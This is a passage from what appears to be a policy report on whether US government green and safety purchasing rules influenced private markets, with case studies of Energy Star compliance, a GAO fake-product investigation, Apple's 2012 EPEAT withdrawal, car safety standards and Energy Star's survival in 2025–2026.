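| E85 in the US, Corts | Market | Unknown | Stations selling E85 | One more station per 100–170 government vehicles | Not measured |
| E85 in the US, Shriver | Market | Unknown | Private purchases of flex-fuel vehicles | 12% more a year for each additional station | Yes for cars, but most owners did not use E85 |
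| Organic food in Sweden, Lindström and colleagues | Market | 8–18% of organic sales | Organic farmland | About 4% more land for 10% more purchasing | They rose, but the cause is unclear |
| Green buildings in California, Simcoe and Toffel | Market | About 11% of LEED registrations | Private LEED registrations | 2.1 more a year per city | Probably |
| Cleaning services in Sweden, Lundberg and colleagues | Bidders | Unknown | Which firms took part | No consistent effect | Not measured |
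| Various products in Germany, Krieger and Zipperer | Winners | Unknown | Introduction of greener products | 20 percentage points more likely | Not measured |
| Listed green products in China, Zou and colleagues | Winners and their supply chains | Unknown | Green innovation | Higher amount and quality | Not measured |
| Recycled materials in the US, Chiappinelli and colleagues | Winners | Green contracts were about 0.04% of winners' revenue | Emissions relative to assets | About 5% lower | Winners' private revenue rose, but this includes ordinary products |

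## Did agencies follow the rules, and did certified products perform as claimed?

The law required federal drivers to use E85 whenever they could get it, but about three-quarters of the time they bought gasoline instead. For years, agencies were similarly indifferent to the rules on energy-efficient products. This noncompliance weakens any effect on private markets, because a manufacturer has little reason to redesign a product for a customer who doesn't ask for the new design. Even buyers who do ask may gain nothing if sellers can get the label without meeting its requirements.

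### Contracts that did not ask for efficient products

From 2005, section 104 of the Energy Policy Act required agencies to buy Energy Star or FEMP-designated products. In *A Review of Federal Agency Compliance with Energy-Efficient Procurement Laws*, Capanna, Devranoglu and Loper (2008) checked in the summer of 2007 whether agencies were asking for these products. They worked for the Alliance to Save Energy, a group that promotes efficiency, and FEMP paid for the study. They searched the website where agencies advertise contracts worth more than $25,000 and found 164 solicitations (invitations to bid) that included at least one covered product.

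Only 12 of the 164 solicitations, or 7 percent, set an efficiency level, cited the requirement or asked for Energy Star or FEMP-designated products. Eight more mentioned efficiency loosely, for example by asking for a "green roof". Even the EPA, which helps run Energy Star, complied in just two of its ten solicitations.

Capanna and colleagues also spoke to 25 procurement officials. Two knew the requirement in detail and thought it was partly their job to apply it. Sixteen did not know about it, or had heard of it but were unsure which products it covered. Most said they bought whatever employees requested. The engineers who wrote many of those requests assumed that procurement staff would handle the regulations.

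A solicitation shows what an agency asked for, but the website did not record which products the winning vendor delivered. Agencies may have received efficient products more than 7 percent of the time, especially in markets such as computer monitors, where nearly every product already qualified. But an agency that received an efficient product without asking for one gave the manufacturer no reason to change its products.

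### Small purchases and missing records

Much federal buying never goes through a solicitation. In fiscal year 2004, more than 300,000 government employees held purchasing cards, and they spent $17 billion in 26.5 million transactions, averaging about $640 each. The Federal Energy Management Program tells agencies that the efficiency requirement covers these purchases too, but procurement officials usually handle only the larger orders. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *The Path to Savings* emphasises that price helps determine who buys a product, and that different buyers receive different training and review.

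The government's own online shops could have prevented many of these mistakes, since section 104 required GSA and the Defense Logistics Agency to supply only qualifying products in covered categories. In 2007, GSA's site offered no qualifying model in 41 of 63 categories, and the Defense Logistics Agency's offered none in 59 of 74. The two agencies resisted removing non-qualifying products because they thought their job was to supply what their customers wanted, not to enforce regulations. Their main customer was the military, which could claim an exemption for combat equipment. Capanna and colleagues considered the agencies' position inconsistent with the law.

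Congress then gave both agencies until August 2008 to phase out products that did not qualify. The deadline does not seem to have solved the problem. Scodel and DeMates (2015) still noted in *From Policy to Compliance* that shoppers on GSA's site might have to take extra steps to find a green product.

Nobody knew how much the government was spending on green products in total, because its purchasing systems recorded dollars but not whether a product was green. A 1976 law required agencies to track their spending on any item available with recycled content if they spent more than $10,000 a year on it. Most agencies still had no reliable way to do this 25 years later, according to Government Executive's *Agencies don’t track environmentally friendly purchases* (2001), which drew on *Federal Procurement* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The four major buying agencies told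 the auditors that they had not changed their practices to buy more environmentally preferable products, partly because the EPA had been slow to develop its program for such products.

That program, Environmentally Preferable Purchasing, dates from Clinton's October 1993 order. It writes guidance and helps develop standards for federal buyers, and is also meant to make the wider consumer market greener. For EPA's *Evaluation of the Environmentally Preferable Purchasing Program* (2013), the consulting firm Industrial Economics searched for a complete source of federal purchasing data and concluded that none existed. The EPA did not track what share of its own purchases was green.

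Electronics had the best records. Agencies bought about 970,000 EPEAT-registered products in 2008 and 2.9 million in 2009. Purchases of registered products other than monitors fell by about a third in 2010, perhaps because a temporary increase in government spending had ended. But the evaluators had no figures for the unregistered computers that agencies bought, so they could not tell whether agencies had met Bush's 95 percent target.

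The evaluators also surveyed more than 2,500 federal purchasers. Over the previous three years, 43 percent had become more favourable to green purchasing and only 5 percent less so. Green purchasing was much more common than in a similar survey in 2001, but most purchasers still considered the environment only occasionally. These answers may be too flattering, since purchasers were reporting on their own compliance with government policy.

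Exceptions, which an agency's head must justify in writing, do not fill the gap in the records. An agency might claim one for a backup appliance that uses too little electricity to justify the higher price of an efficient model. The Department of Energy proposed in 2007 that agencies report the number, value and type of these exceptions every year. Its current guidance asks purchasers to document an exception in the acquisition package or purchasing record, which is of little use to outsiders. Purchasers who do not know about the requirement will not file exceptions, so a count of exceptions could not show how often agencies broke the rule.

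### What improved compliance

Several officials told Capanna and colleagues that the requirement seemed unimportant because it had no standard contract clause, while many other rules did. The government added one in December 2007, which was an inexpensive remedy. When the Alliance repeated its review in 2010, it found that 46 percent of solicitations referred to the efficiency rules in some way, up from 12 percent on a similarly loose test in 2007. The clause probably caused much of the increase, though there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

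Scodel and DeMates, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, applied stricter tests to 765 solicitations from the 2015 fiscal year. They counted a solicitation as legally compliant if it contained the clause or set a suitable efficiency level. They also judged whether it was likely to get the agency an efficient product. For a direct purchase, the technical specification had to require one. For an indirect purchase, such as a maintenance contract under which the contractor would choose equipment later, the solicitation had to require the contractor to buy efficient products.

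| Solicitations reviewed | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2007, Capanna and colleagues | Clear reference to the requirement | 7% |
| 2007, Capanna and colleagues | Any mention of efficiency | 12% |
| 2010, Alliance to Save Energy | Any reference to the efficiency rules | 46% |
| 2015, Scodel and DeMates | Contract clause or suitable efficiency level | 49% |
| 2015, Scodel and DeMates | Direct purchases likely to be efficient | 39% |
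| 2015, Scodel and DeMates | Indirect purchases likely to be efficient | 17% |

So the clause made it easier to comply on paper than in practice. A contracting officer can paste it into a contract without knowing which products it covers, leaving the vendor to work that out. The result for indirect purchases is especially worrying because a single contract can last for years and lead to many purchases.

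Compliance also varied widely under the same law. GSA included the clause or an efficiency level more than 80 percent of the time, while the Department of Labor did so 23 percent of the time. Within the Navy, the rate was 94 percent at the command that handles facilities and 29 percent at the one that handles ships. Scodel and DeMates could not explain these differences, but an office's own routines seem to matter a great deal.

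A simple label seemed to help. Agencies properly specified 42 percent of products in Energy Star categories, compared with 30 percent in categories where they had to look up FEMP's efficiency level, which is harder than asking for a label. But FEMP's categories also include equipment such as large boilers, which agencies tend to buy as part of complicated building projects, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

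*Changing Institutional Procurement Behavior to Achieve Energy Savings* describes how FEMP began contacting contracting officers in 2016 while they were still preparing purchases. Compliance rose by about 10 percent over the next two years. Berkeley Lab's *Federal Energy Efficient Product Procurement* reports that use of the clause rose 12 percent between 2015 and 2022. Even if this means percentage points, about four in ten solicitations would still not have met the requirement in 2022, 17 years after Congress made it law. The lab estimates that full compliance would save the government about $310 million a year.

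Partial compliance by agencies can reduce a rule's influence more than it seems. In the invented example of the seller's choice, the government bought 5 percent of a firm's units, and the firm would make a separate compliant version if compliance added up to $20 to the cost of each unit. Suppose only half of the government's buyers insist on the feature. Refusing to serve them now costs the firm $1.25 million in lost profit, but a separate version costs at least $1.5 million, so the firm will never make one. It will comply everywhere if the extra cost per unit is below $0.75. Otherwise, it will keep selling the old product to buyers who don't insist on the feature.

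But manufacturers cannot know in advance which buyers will insist on certified products. According to Harris and colleagues, manufacturers rushed to join Energy Star as soon as Clinton signed his order in 1993, before anyone could have measured whether agencies were following it. A rule that agencies often ignore may therefore still influence firms for a while, until their salespeople learn that they can win contracts without complying.

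### The gas-powered alarm clock

A buyer who follows the rules still depends on the label being accurate. Between June 2009 and March 2010, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested how hard it was to get an Energy Star label for a product that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how they invented four manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. The program accepted all four as partners within two weeks and gave them access to the logos before it had approved any of their products.

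The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products with made-up efficiency figures. Energy Star approved 15, rejected 2 and had not answered on the other 3 when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a room air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster attached, and an alarm clock described as gas-powered and the size of a small generator. EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the clock's description, because an automated system handled the application and the energy figures looked plausible.

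Energy Star rejected products only when officials enforced a requirement for third-party confirmation. Only 4 of the 20 products needed it. Officials enforced the requirement for two of them, a light bulb and a ventilating fan, and rejected both. For the air cleaner, they accepted an email from the fake company instead of checking with the testing laboratory. They had not decided on the fourth, a string of decorative lights. Of the 16 products that needed no outside confirmation, Energy Star approved 14 and rejected none.

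The test does not show how many real certified products failed to meet the standard. GAO did not examine the program's checks on products already on sale, and a real manufacturer has a reputation to lose. But officials acknowledged that they tested only high-volume products after sale, and they relied partly on manufacturers to report their rivals. Such reports sometimes worked. After competitors complained about LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy eventually ordered the company to remove the label from some of them. The program also warned applicants that false statements were a crime, though its forms cited the wrong part of the federal code.

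The fake companies attracted customers, which is the most troubling detail for government purchasing. One received requests for large recurring orders of a power adapter from firms that had found it on the Energy Star website. Because the law required federal agencies to buy products with the label, a purchaser following the law could have tried to order from the same company.

The EPA had already published a plan for independent testing in December 2009, and it moved to third-party certification in 2010. Senator Susan Collins, who had requested the investigation, wrote in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Uncovering Flaws in the Energy Star Program* that the Department of Energy had also subpoenaed three companies over lamps that failed federal efficiency standards. Manufacturers objected to the cost of outside certification. The program later adopted a mixed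 system in which some products need a third party's approval and manufacturers can certify others themselves.

The two rejections suggest that this change should keep out invented products, at least when officials follow up. It is harder to catch a real product whose test results overstate its performance. We would need to compare how often certified products failed independent tests before and after 2010 to know whether the new system worked.

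A purchasing norm therefore needs an attribute that someone other than the seller can test, and someone has to test it. Any competent laboratory can measure a computer monitor's electricity use, but an outsider would find it harder to verify how a company trained an AI model. Even so, Energy Star labeled monitors for 18 years, starting in 1992, before it required manufacturers to have an independent laboratory confirm their figures.

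### Computers that could sleep

A product can also pass a properly run test and still save less energy than its buyer expects. Harris and colleagues explain that a computer had to be able to go to sleep automatically to earn the label. Whether it did so in an office depended on settings that its user or the IT department could change.

Based on the figures in FEMP's 2012 example, an agency that bought only certified desktops but then disabled their sleep feature would lose 63 percent of the possible saving. If half of its computers went to sleep as intended, it would still lose 31 percent.

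Clinton's order required computers to be delivered with their sleep settings on, and Bush's similar instruction in 2007 suggests that this had not been enough. The EPA also ran the Federal Electronics Challenge, a voluntary program for government offices. According to the 2013 evaluation, the EPA's own offices enabled the sleep settings at much higher rates than other participants. Because these rates differed, the government cannot work out how much electricity it is saving just by counting certified computers, and someone has to check the computers after staff start using them.

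### Products that just meet the limit

Manufacturers can also design products to only just meet the label's requirements. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, found this pattern in refrigerators sold in the United States from 2003 to 2011. Every model had to meet a federal limit on electricity use, and to earn the Energy Star label it had to use at least a certain percentage less than that limit. The required percentage rose from 10 to 15 percent in 2004 and to 20 percent in 2008.

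Most models just met either the minimum standard or the Energy Star requirement. When the EPA announced a stricter requirement, manufacturers introduced models within the same year that met it, and later stopped selling the ones that had lost the label. They offered few models that did better than the label required, unless a new requirement was coming. This clustering is hard to explain as a coincidence of engineering, because it moved each time the requirement changed.

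Simcoe and Toffel had warned about this weakness of pass-or-fail rules. Houde suggests that manufacturers lose interest in very efficient models when enough customers look only for the label. Manufacturers may also hold back better designs to keep the EPA from tightening the requirement. A government that tells its agencies to buy Energy Star refrigerators gives manufacturers one more reason to only just meet the requirement, though households were presumably much more important customers in this market.

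By the manufacturers' own figures, certified refrigerators that met the 2008 requirement used an average of 504 kilowatt-hours a year, 18 percent less than models that had never qualified, even though they were slightly larger. Raising the requirement also reduced clustering, but only temporarily, because manufacturers soon gathered at the new limit. An agency that wants better products has to keep tightening its standard or reward suppliers that exceed it.

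Buyers paid for the label as well as for the efficiency. When the requirement changed in April 2008, 1,193 refrigerator models at a large retailer lost their certification, although the refrigerators had not changed. Their prices fell by roughly 1 to 6 percent compared with other models. The evidence is stronger for manufacturers' list prices than for what customers paid. When Houde excluded models that had never had the label, most of his estimates of the effect on what customers paid were too small to distinguish from zero. Two other comparisons also pointed to a premium of 1 to 6 percent.

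Some customers were willing to pay more for the Energy Star label than they would save on electricity. In the United States, refrigerators also carry a compulsory label showing their estimated running costs. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, found that the simpler Energy Star logo may lead some people to think about energy for the first time, but others to ignore the more accurate information on the compulsory label. A federal purchaser who asks only for the logo could make the same mistake and overlook a cheaper or more efficient model.

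The premium also matters for who should pay to check the products. Houde simulated a licensing fee on manufacturers and found that it could easily cover the cost of running Energy Star, with little harm to the environment. But manufacturers would pass almost all of it on to customers, and the higher prices would discourage some of them from buying certified models. Every fee he considered left society slightly worse off, which is an argument for paying for certification with public money.

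## Can a small public buyer move a large seller in a concentrated market?

A manufacturer can safely ignore a purchasing rule that agencies don't follow. But in July 2012 San Francisco said it would apply its green purchasing rule to Apple, and within days Apple reversed a decision it had been publicly defending. The city bought almost nothing from Apple. If the city caused the reversal, the government's share of a market matters much less than the seller's-choice calculation suggests. The American car industry is a harder test, because it had only a few big manufacturers and some of the safety features were expensive.

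### Apple leaves EPEAT and returns

Apple helped create the EPEAT standard in 2006. By mid-2012 it had 39 desktops, notebooks and monitors on the registry, all with the highest rating, according to Michigan Public's *Apple's Change Of Heart On Green Certification*. It then released a thinner laptop, the MacBook Pro with Retina display. Route Fifty's *Apple rejoins EPEAT, but says standards must catch up to innovation* reports that the repair site iFixit took one apart and found that Apple had glued the battery to the frame so tightly that removing it risked a puncture.

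On 29 June, Apple told EPEAT that it was withdrawing all its products and would submit no new ones. It reportedly said its "design direction" no longer fitted the requirements (*Apple's EPEAT Tribulations Highlight the Importance of Certifications*, a 2012 newsletter article by the law firm Wiley Rein). Apple had never submitted the new laptop, and the 39 older products still met the standard. Apple could have left those products on the registry without anyone noticing (Elmer-DeWitt, *Apple working to "refresh" the green PC standards it dropped*, 2012).

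The Wall Street Journal reported the withdrawal on 6 July. Three days later, San Francisco officials told the newspaper they would write to all 50 city agencies saying that Apple's laptops and desktops "will no longer qualify" for purchase with city funds. MacDailyNews' *San Francisco to block Mac purchases citing lack of environmental EPEAT certification* (2012) quotes the report. TheBlaze's *San Fran to Apple* (2012) reports that Melanie Nutter, the city's environment director, said she hoped this would make Apple "reconsider its participation".

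Apple responded within hours of the San Francisco story, saying that its products met the strictest Energy Star requirements and were better than others in areas EPEAT did not measure, such as the removal of toxic materials.

By 12 July the city was using milder language. Nutter told the news agency AFP that there was "no ban or boycott" and that the city would only remind its agencies of their existing purchasing policy, as *San Francisco sours on Apple computers* (2012) reports. At about the same time, Apple called EPEAT to discuss returning. On 13 July its head of hardware engineering, Bob Mansfield, called the withdrawal "a mistake" in a published letter and said all eligible Apple products were back on the registry.

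### Why did Apple change its mind?

San Francisco's own spending was too small to explain it. Route Fifty reports that Apple products accounted for only $45,000 of the city's $200 million technology budget. Even at a 50% profit margin, Apple stood to lose only $22,500 in profit.

But many other buyers used the same registry. In 2008 San Francisco's mayor directed city departments to buy EPEAT-registered computers, and federal agencies had Bush's 95 percent target. Thousands of other organisations, including states, universities and large companies, also followed the standard. When Apple left the registry, it stopped meeting all of these rules at once, and no official had to organise a boycott.

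Apple may have tried to offer its customers an alternative to EPEAT. A reseller wrote on a mailing list for federal Apple users that Apple planned to have UL, a product-testing company, certify its environmental record. But a buyer whose rule named EPEAT would have had to change the rule or make an exception before accepting another certificate, so it was much simpler for Apple to rejoin.

The threat to Apple's federal sales was smaller than the 95 percent rule suggests. Reichard (2012), in *Apple pulls all products from EPEAT certification*, a message to the same list, quoted a press report based on interviews with procurement officials at three federal agencies. All three planned to keep buying Macs. One said agencies could easily waive the rule for "mission-critical applications", and that nearly everything his agency needed Macs for fit that description. Even without a waiver, an agency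 could have bought up to 5 percent of its computers from outside the registry.

According to the same press report, most federal purchases from Apple were iPads and iPhones, for which EPEAT had no standards yet. Answers from three unnamed officials are not much evidence, and the officials spoke before San Francisco acted. But their answers are consistent with how often agencies ignored the energy-efficiency rules.

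Universities may have been a bigger concern. At least two said they would review their Apple purchases, according to the Wiley Rein article. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the sales at risk. Industry analysts told Michigan Public that the financial damage would probably have been small, but that Apple's reputation had clearly suffered.

Mansfield wrote in his letter that Apple had heard from "many loyal Apple customers who were disappointed". The Wiley Rein article offers a plausible link between these customers and the public buyers. Most consumers don't look for EPEAT products, but they notice when their city or old university stops buying a brand. On this view, San Francisco mattered because its decision made the news. Reputation seems the best explanation for such a fast reversal, although a company that feared losing contracts would also rather say that it had listened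 to loyal customers.

Whatever Apple's reason for coming back, it did not have to redesign anything, because the 39 products had met the standard all along. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether the same pressure could have made Apple change a product.

### The glued-in battery gets a Gold rating

Elmer-DeWitt noted with surprise in *Stop the presses! Apple admits it made a mistake* (2012) that the new MacBook Pro appeared on the registry with a Gold rating the day Apple returned. The rating could appear that quickly because manufacturers graded their own products and EPEAT checked them later. Barbara Kyle of the Electronics TakeBack Coalition, a recycling group, doubted that the rating would survive a check, according to MacRumors' *Retina MacBook Pro Could Lose EPEAT Status* (2012).

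On 12 October, EPEAT announced that all five ultra-thin notebooks it had tested had passed. They included models from Apple, Lenovo, Samsung and Toshiba, according to Engadget's *Apple, other thin laptop makers pass latest round of EPEAT tests* (2012). *EPEAT certifies controversial MacBook Pro* (2012) reports that testers took each notebook apart in under 20 minutes and removed its battery in between 30 seconds and two minutes. In July, EPEAT's chief executive, Robert Frisbee, had said that if a manufacturer glues the battery to the case, "you can't recycle the case and you can't recycle the battery". After the tests, a spokeswoman said EPEAT no longer had this concern about the MacBook.

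Greenpeace objected that registering computers with hard-to-replace batteries would mean less recycling and more electronic waste, according to TriplePundit (2012). EPEAT had issued clarifications of its standard along with the approvals, and iFixit's founder, Kyle Wiens, thought they watered it down. The Next Web's *The EPEAT caves on repairability, gives Retina MacBook Pro a Gold rating* (2012) described the clarifications as making the standard friendlier to thin laptops. EPEAT replied that its reviewers had followed the text as written and that critics should raise their concerns in the next update, according to MacRumors' *EPEAT Defends Verification of Ultrathin Notebooks for Environmental Registry* (2012).

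The test results gave EPEAT a legitimate reason to change its mind. If recyclers can remove a battery in two minutes, the glue is not much of an obstacle to recycling, though it may still stop an ordinary owner from replacing the battery. But EPEAT also had an interest in passing these laptops, because manufacturers' fees supported the registry and Apple was helping to revise the standard. Without Apple in the registry, many agencies would also have had to choose between their purchasing rule and their Macs, and the three federal officials had already chosen the Macs.

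Apple kept both its design and its Gold rating, though there is no evidence of a deal between Apple and EPEAT, and the clarifications also helped Apple's competitors. Public buyers helped bring Apple back to the registry, but they did not get a laptop with a battery that was easier to replace.

### Safety standards for government cars

Three companies dominated American carmaking in the 1960s, and they had little commercial reason to make their cars safer. They thought that the public would not pay for safety and that talking about it hurt sales, according to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a study for the Department of Transportation. Congress began with the government's own cars. In August 1964 it passed *Public Law 88-515* (1964), which barred federal agencies from buying cars without the safety devices that GSA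 required.

GSA had a year to publish its standards, which would take effect a year and 90 days after publication. It issued 17 standards in June 1965 for 1967 model-year cars, as GAO reported in a 1976 study of car safety. They covered features such as windshield wipers and washers.

The timing makes it nearly impossible to measure the effect of these standards on private customers. They took effect in about September 1966, and on 9 September President Johnson signed the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, which provided for minimum safety standards for all new cars. From then on, a company that made its cars safer might have been preparing for the new law rather than trying to win federal orders. About 30 states had already required front seat belts in all new cars.

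GSA's work also influenced private cars through federal regulation. The 1966 act gave the government less than five months to issue its first standards and required it to base them on "existing safety standards". GSA's were ready to use. Of the first 22 standards for passenger cars, 16 came at least partly from GSA's, according to Bunch and Kubacki.

The steering column is a good example. A rigid column could crush the driver's chest in a head-on crash, so engineers designed columns that absorb energy when the driver hits them. The federal standard limited the force on the chest to 2,500 pounds in an impact at 15 miles per hour. According to Bunch and Kubacki, regulators had so little time that they rewrote GSA's purchasing standard. By then, manufacturers had been working on energy-absorbing columns for more than eight years, and all General Motors cars and some Chryslers already had them.

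This research had started well before the 1964 law, so GSA did not cause the invention. It may have encouraged General Motors to put the new column into all its cars sooner, but there is not enough evidence to confirm this. Several other features, such as improved door latches, were already standard across the industry when the federal rules were introduced. This helps explain why manufacturers supported nearly all of the first rules, though Bunch and Kubacki took their account of the industry's views from a man who had monitored safety standards for its trade association.

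GSA had borrowed from standards written by groups such as the Society of Automotive Engineers. Its main contribution was probably to collect good existing practice in a form that regulators could quickly apply to everyone. That was useful, but it wasn't spillover, because private customers got the features because the law required them.

GAO estimated from crash records that cars from the 1966 to 1968 model years had 15 to 25 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries than older cars. The first national standards applied to 1968 models, so some of the improvement probably came before them. State seat-belt laws, GSA's standards and the manufacturers' own research could all have contributed.

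After 1966, GSA seems to have stopped developing advanced standards. The new act allowed governments to set standards for their own cars above the legal minimum, but in 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board's *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* urged GSA to "again" develop advanced standards.

The government also could not legally pay more than $1,500 wholesale for a new sedan, and by 1968 it was short of bids (Walberg 1968, in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet). GSA considered buying compact cars instead, possibly foreign ones. A buyer with a fixed budget cannot easily insist on extra equipment when only a few companies can supply it and all of them can sell their cars elsewhere.

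### Five thousand Fords with airbags

In the early 1980s, GSA tried again with airbags. Regulators had already planned to require airbags or automatic seat belts in all cars made after September 1983, according to GAO's *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979). The Reagan administration cancelled that requirement in 1981, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the administration had not properly justified the cancellation. Carmakers therefore had reason to expect a new rule when GSA asked for bids on 5,000 cars with driver-side airbags.

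Ford was the only company to bid, while General Motors opposed the request. GAO estimated in *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) that the airbags added about $1,050 to the cost of each car, or $5.25 million for the whole order. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, paid the extra cost. Ford adapted several main parts from an experimental system it had built in 1981, according to *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*.

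At the delivery of the Ford Tempo sedans in February 1985, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said she hoped the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to anyone who wanted them, and that private businesses would "follow suit" (*Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, 1985). Ford offered the system to commercial fleets, and some businesses did follow, including the insurer Travelers, which ordered 600 cars. Insurers had a financial interest in preventing injuries, so they were more likely than most customers to want airbags.

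These orders were tiny compared with the car market. Sales figures in GAO's 1976 study imply that Americans bought an average of about 9.6 million cars a year from 1966 to 1974. At that rate, 5,000 cars would be about one in every 1,900 sold in a year. Airbag makers said the cost would fall to about $200 per car if airbags became standard equipment, but GSA's order was far too small to bring this about. Ford had made a version of the Tempo with airbags for the government and other fleets, but ordinary Tempos still came without them.

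On 11 July 1984, seven months before the delivery, Dole had taken the much bigger step of signing an order that would require driver-side airbags or automatic seat belts in all new cars by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988) reports that Chrysler made driver-side airbags standard on six lines of cars in 1988, as this deadline approached. By then, GSA had bought another 1,500 airbag-equipped Fords, for a total of only 6,500.

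The whole industry clearly acted mainly because the law required it to, not because of the government's purchases. But the law does not fully explain why companies chose airbags, since automatic seat belts would also have satisfied it. The government's cars may have helped by showing that airbags worked in everyday use. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) reported that airbags had inflated in 126 crashes of federal Tempos and 41 crashes of police cars with a similar system. None of those crashes caused severe or critical injuries.

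The fleet was too small to show how many injuries airbags prevented, as GAO had warned in 1984. But it could show that Ford was able to build the system, that the system was reliable, and that drivers accepted it. This was useful to other carmakers, though nobody appears to have measured whether it influenced their decisions. Airbags themselves became compulsory only after Congress passed another law in 1991.

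### When a small buyer has leverage

The cost to the seller largely explains the result in each of these cases. Apple returned to EPEAT because it could do so without changing its products. Carmakers accepted most of the first safety standards because they were already fitting many of the features. Airbags were expensive, so the government had to pay for them, and even then only one company was interested.

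Sellers also faced pressure beyond the government's own orders. Apple faced bad publicity and many buyers who relied on one registry. Carmakers had no such registry, but they could see that regulation was coming. Apple does not appear to have worried about regulation, so a threat of new laws is not always necessary, at least when the request costs little to meet.

It is harder for a small buyer to spread an expensive feature when there are only a few sellers. One willing company can supply the government, as Ford did, and its competitors can keep selling the old product to everyone else. If many buyers share a registry, each seller has more to lose by refusing to meet its standard. However, the biggest sellers also have more reason to influence that standard, and it becomes harder to exclude them.

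## Does a purchasing norm last when the government changes course?

Makers of efficient appliances faced the same kind of uncertainty in 2025 that carmakers had faced over airbags in the early 1980s. President Trump revoked the main executive order on green purchasing on his first day back in office, and its requirements disappeared within weeks. By May his administration was also planning to end Energy Star. But in September 2026 Energy Star was still running, and the law still required federal agencies to buy efficient products.

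### Which purchasing rules disappeared?

President Biden's Executive Order 14057 extended green purchasing beyond what Congress required. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and agencies moved quickly. In *FAR Class Deviation 2025-02 Amendment 1*, Brisbon (2025) instructed purchasing staff at the Department of Health and Human Services to amend open solicitations immediately and existing contracts at the next opportunity. The first version of this memo dates from 19 February, 30 days after the revocation.

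Agencies no longer had to buy products with WaterSense, the EPA's label for water efficiency, or Safer Choice, its label for products with safer chemical ingredients. They also no longer had to follow a longer list of ecolabels that the EPA recommended. These requirements were based on a White House memorandum. A 2023 proposal in the Federal Register had listed them separately from the programs that Congress had created, so it was easy to see which ones a later president could drop.

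The administration then rewrote the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Edwards (2025) reported in October that the council responsible for it had released new text for eight parts, including Part 23, which covers green purchasing. The council's notice, *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, lists removing non-statutory content as one of its aims.

The rewrite kept green purchasing but narrowed it. Under the new Part 23, published as *FAR Overhaul*, agencies must still buy sustainable products wherever practicable, and must put a written justification in the contract file when they don't. The rule covers Energy Star and FEMP-designated products, devices with low standby power, and products with recycled or plant-based content. It does not cover EPEAT, the registry that Apple left and rejoined in 2012, so the regulation no longer backs that registry.

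According to a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the old text expressly covered services and the smallest purchases, but the new text mentions neither. The statute still applies when an employee buys a printer with a government payment card, but the employee is now even less likely to know that.

The old Part 23 also listed "to foster markets for sustainable products and services" among its purposes, which the new one omits. Agencies must still buy the products, but the regulation no longer includes Clinton's hope that other customers will follow.

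Section 104 of the Energy Policy Act still binds agencies. It appears in a copy of the U.S. Code checked for updates in June 2026, and the Department of Energy still tells agencies in *Energy- and Water-Efficient Product Efficiency Programs* to buy devices that use one watt or less in standby.

Older guidance shows the same difference between statutes and orders. In 2012, the Federal Energy Management Program's *Federal Requirements for the Procurement of Energy-Efficient Products* cited the energy laws of 2005 and 2007 alongside Bush's 2007 order. A 2020 copy of the program's list cited the same two laws, but a later order had replaced Bush's 2007 order. Both documents also cited Bush's 2001 standby order, so an order can outlast the president who signed it if his successors don't object.

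However, the statute covers only product categories that Energy Star or FEMP has defined. If the administration had closed Energy Star, section 104 would have remained law, but many of the products it required agencies to buy would no longer have had a label.

### The plan to close Energy Star

EPA officials announced Energy Star's closure in May 2025 at a meeting of the office that ran the program, according to Engadget's *Trump admin announces plans to shut down the Energy Star program*. The administration's budget request also proposed no money for the wider Atmospheric Protection Program, calling it "an overreach of Government authority", according to Facilities Dive. Congress had written Energy Star into law in 2005, so its existence was not the EPA's decision alone. But an administration can take away a program's staff and money while the law remains in place.

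In April 2025, before the announcement, more than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, advocacy groups and local governments signed a letter asking the administration to keep the program, according to KIOS's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it*. ENGIE Impact, which sells energy services to companies, says more than 1,200 organisations lobbied Congress that year.

Congress gave them most of what they wanted. Its spending law for fiscal 2026 directed at least $33,024,000 to Energy Star, the first mandatory annual amount it had set for the program, according to Utility Dive. The bill passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, though members were voting on a large budget package, not just Energy Star. The sum was slightly more than the $32.1 million of 2024, according to The Independent's *The consumer-friendly Energy Star program survived Trump. What about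 other efficiency efforts?*, but funding had been falling for a decade before that.

On 3 March 2026, weeks after Congress had given the program's funding to the EPA, the EPA and the Department of Energy agreed that the Department of Energy would take over Energy Star. Bloomberg Law's *EPA’s Popular Energy Star Program Moved to Energy Department* (2026) reports that Lee Zeldin, the EPA's administrator, had previously spoken of either moving the program there or privatising it. The agencies' *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR® Program* (2026) runs for ten years, but it is not binding and either agency can leave with a year's notice.

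The agreement called for a transition plan within 90 days, but the agencies released it on 28 August, almost three months late. EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026) says the transfer will be complete by July 2027. The Department of Energy will also take over the trademark and the agreements under which countries such as Canada and Japan use the label. Supporters were fairly optimistic. In *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026), one said the department had already shown through the Better Buildings Initiative, another voluntary program, that it could run this kind of partnership.

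The mandatory amount applied only until 30 September 2026. For the following year, the House Appropriations Committee proposed about $33 million, still through the EPA, according to ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*. The Senate had not released its bill at that point.

### Why firms defended a voluntary label

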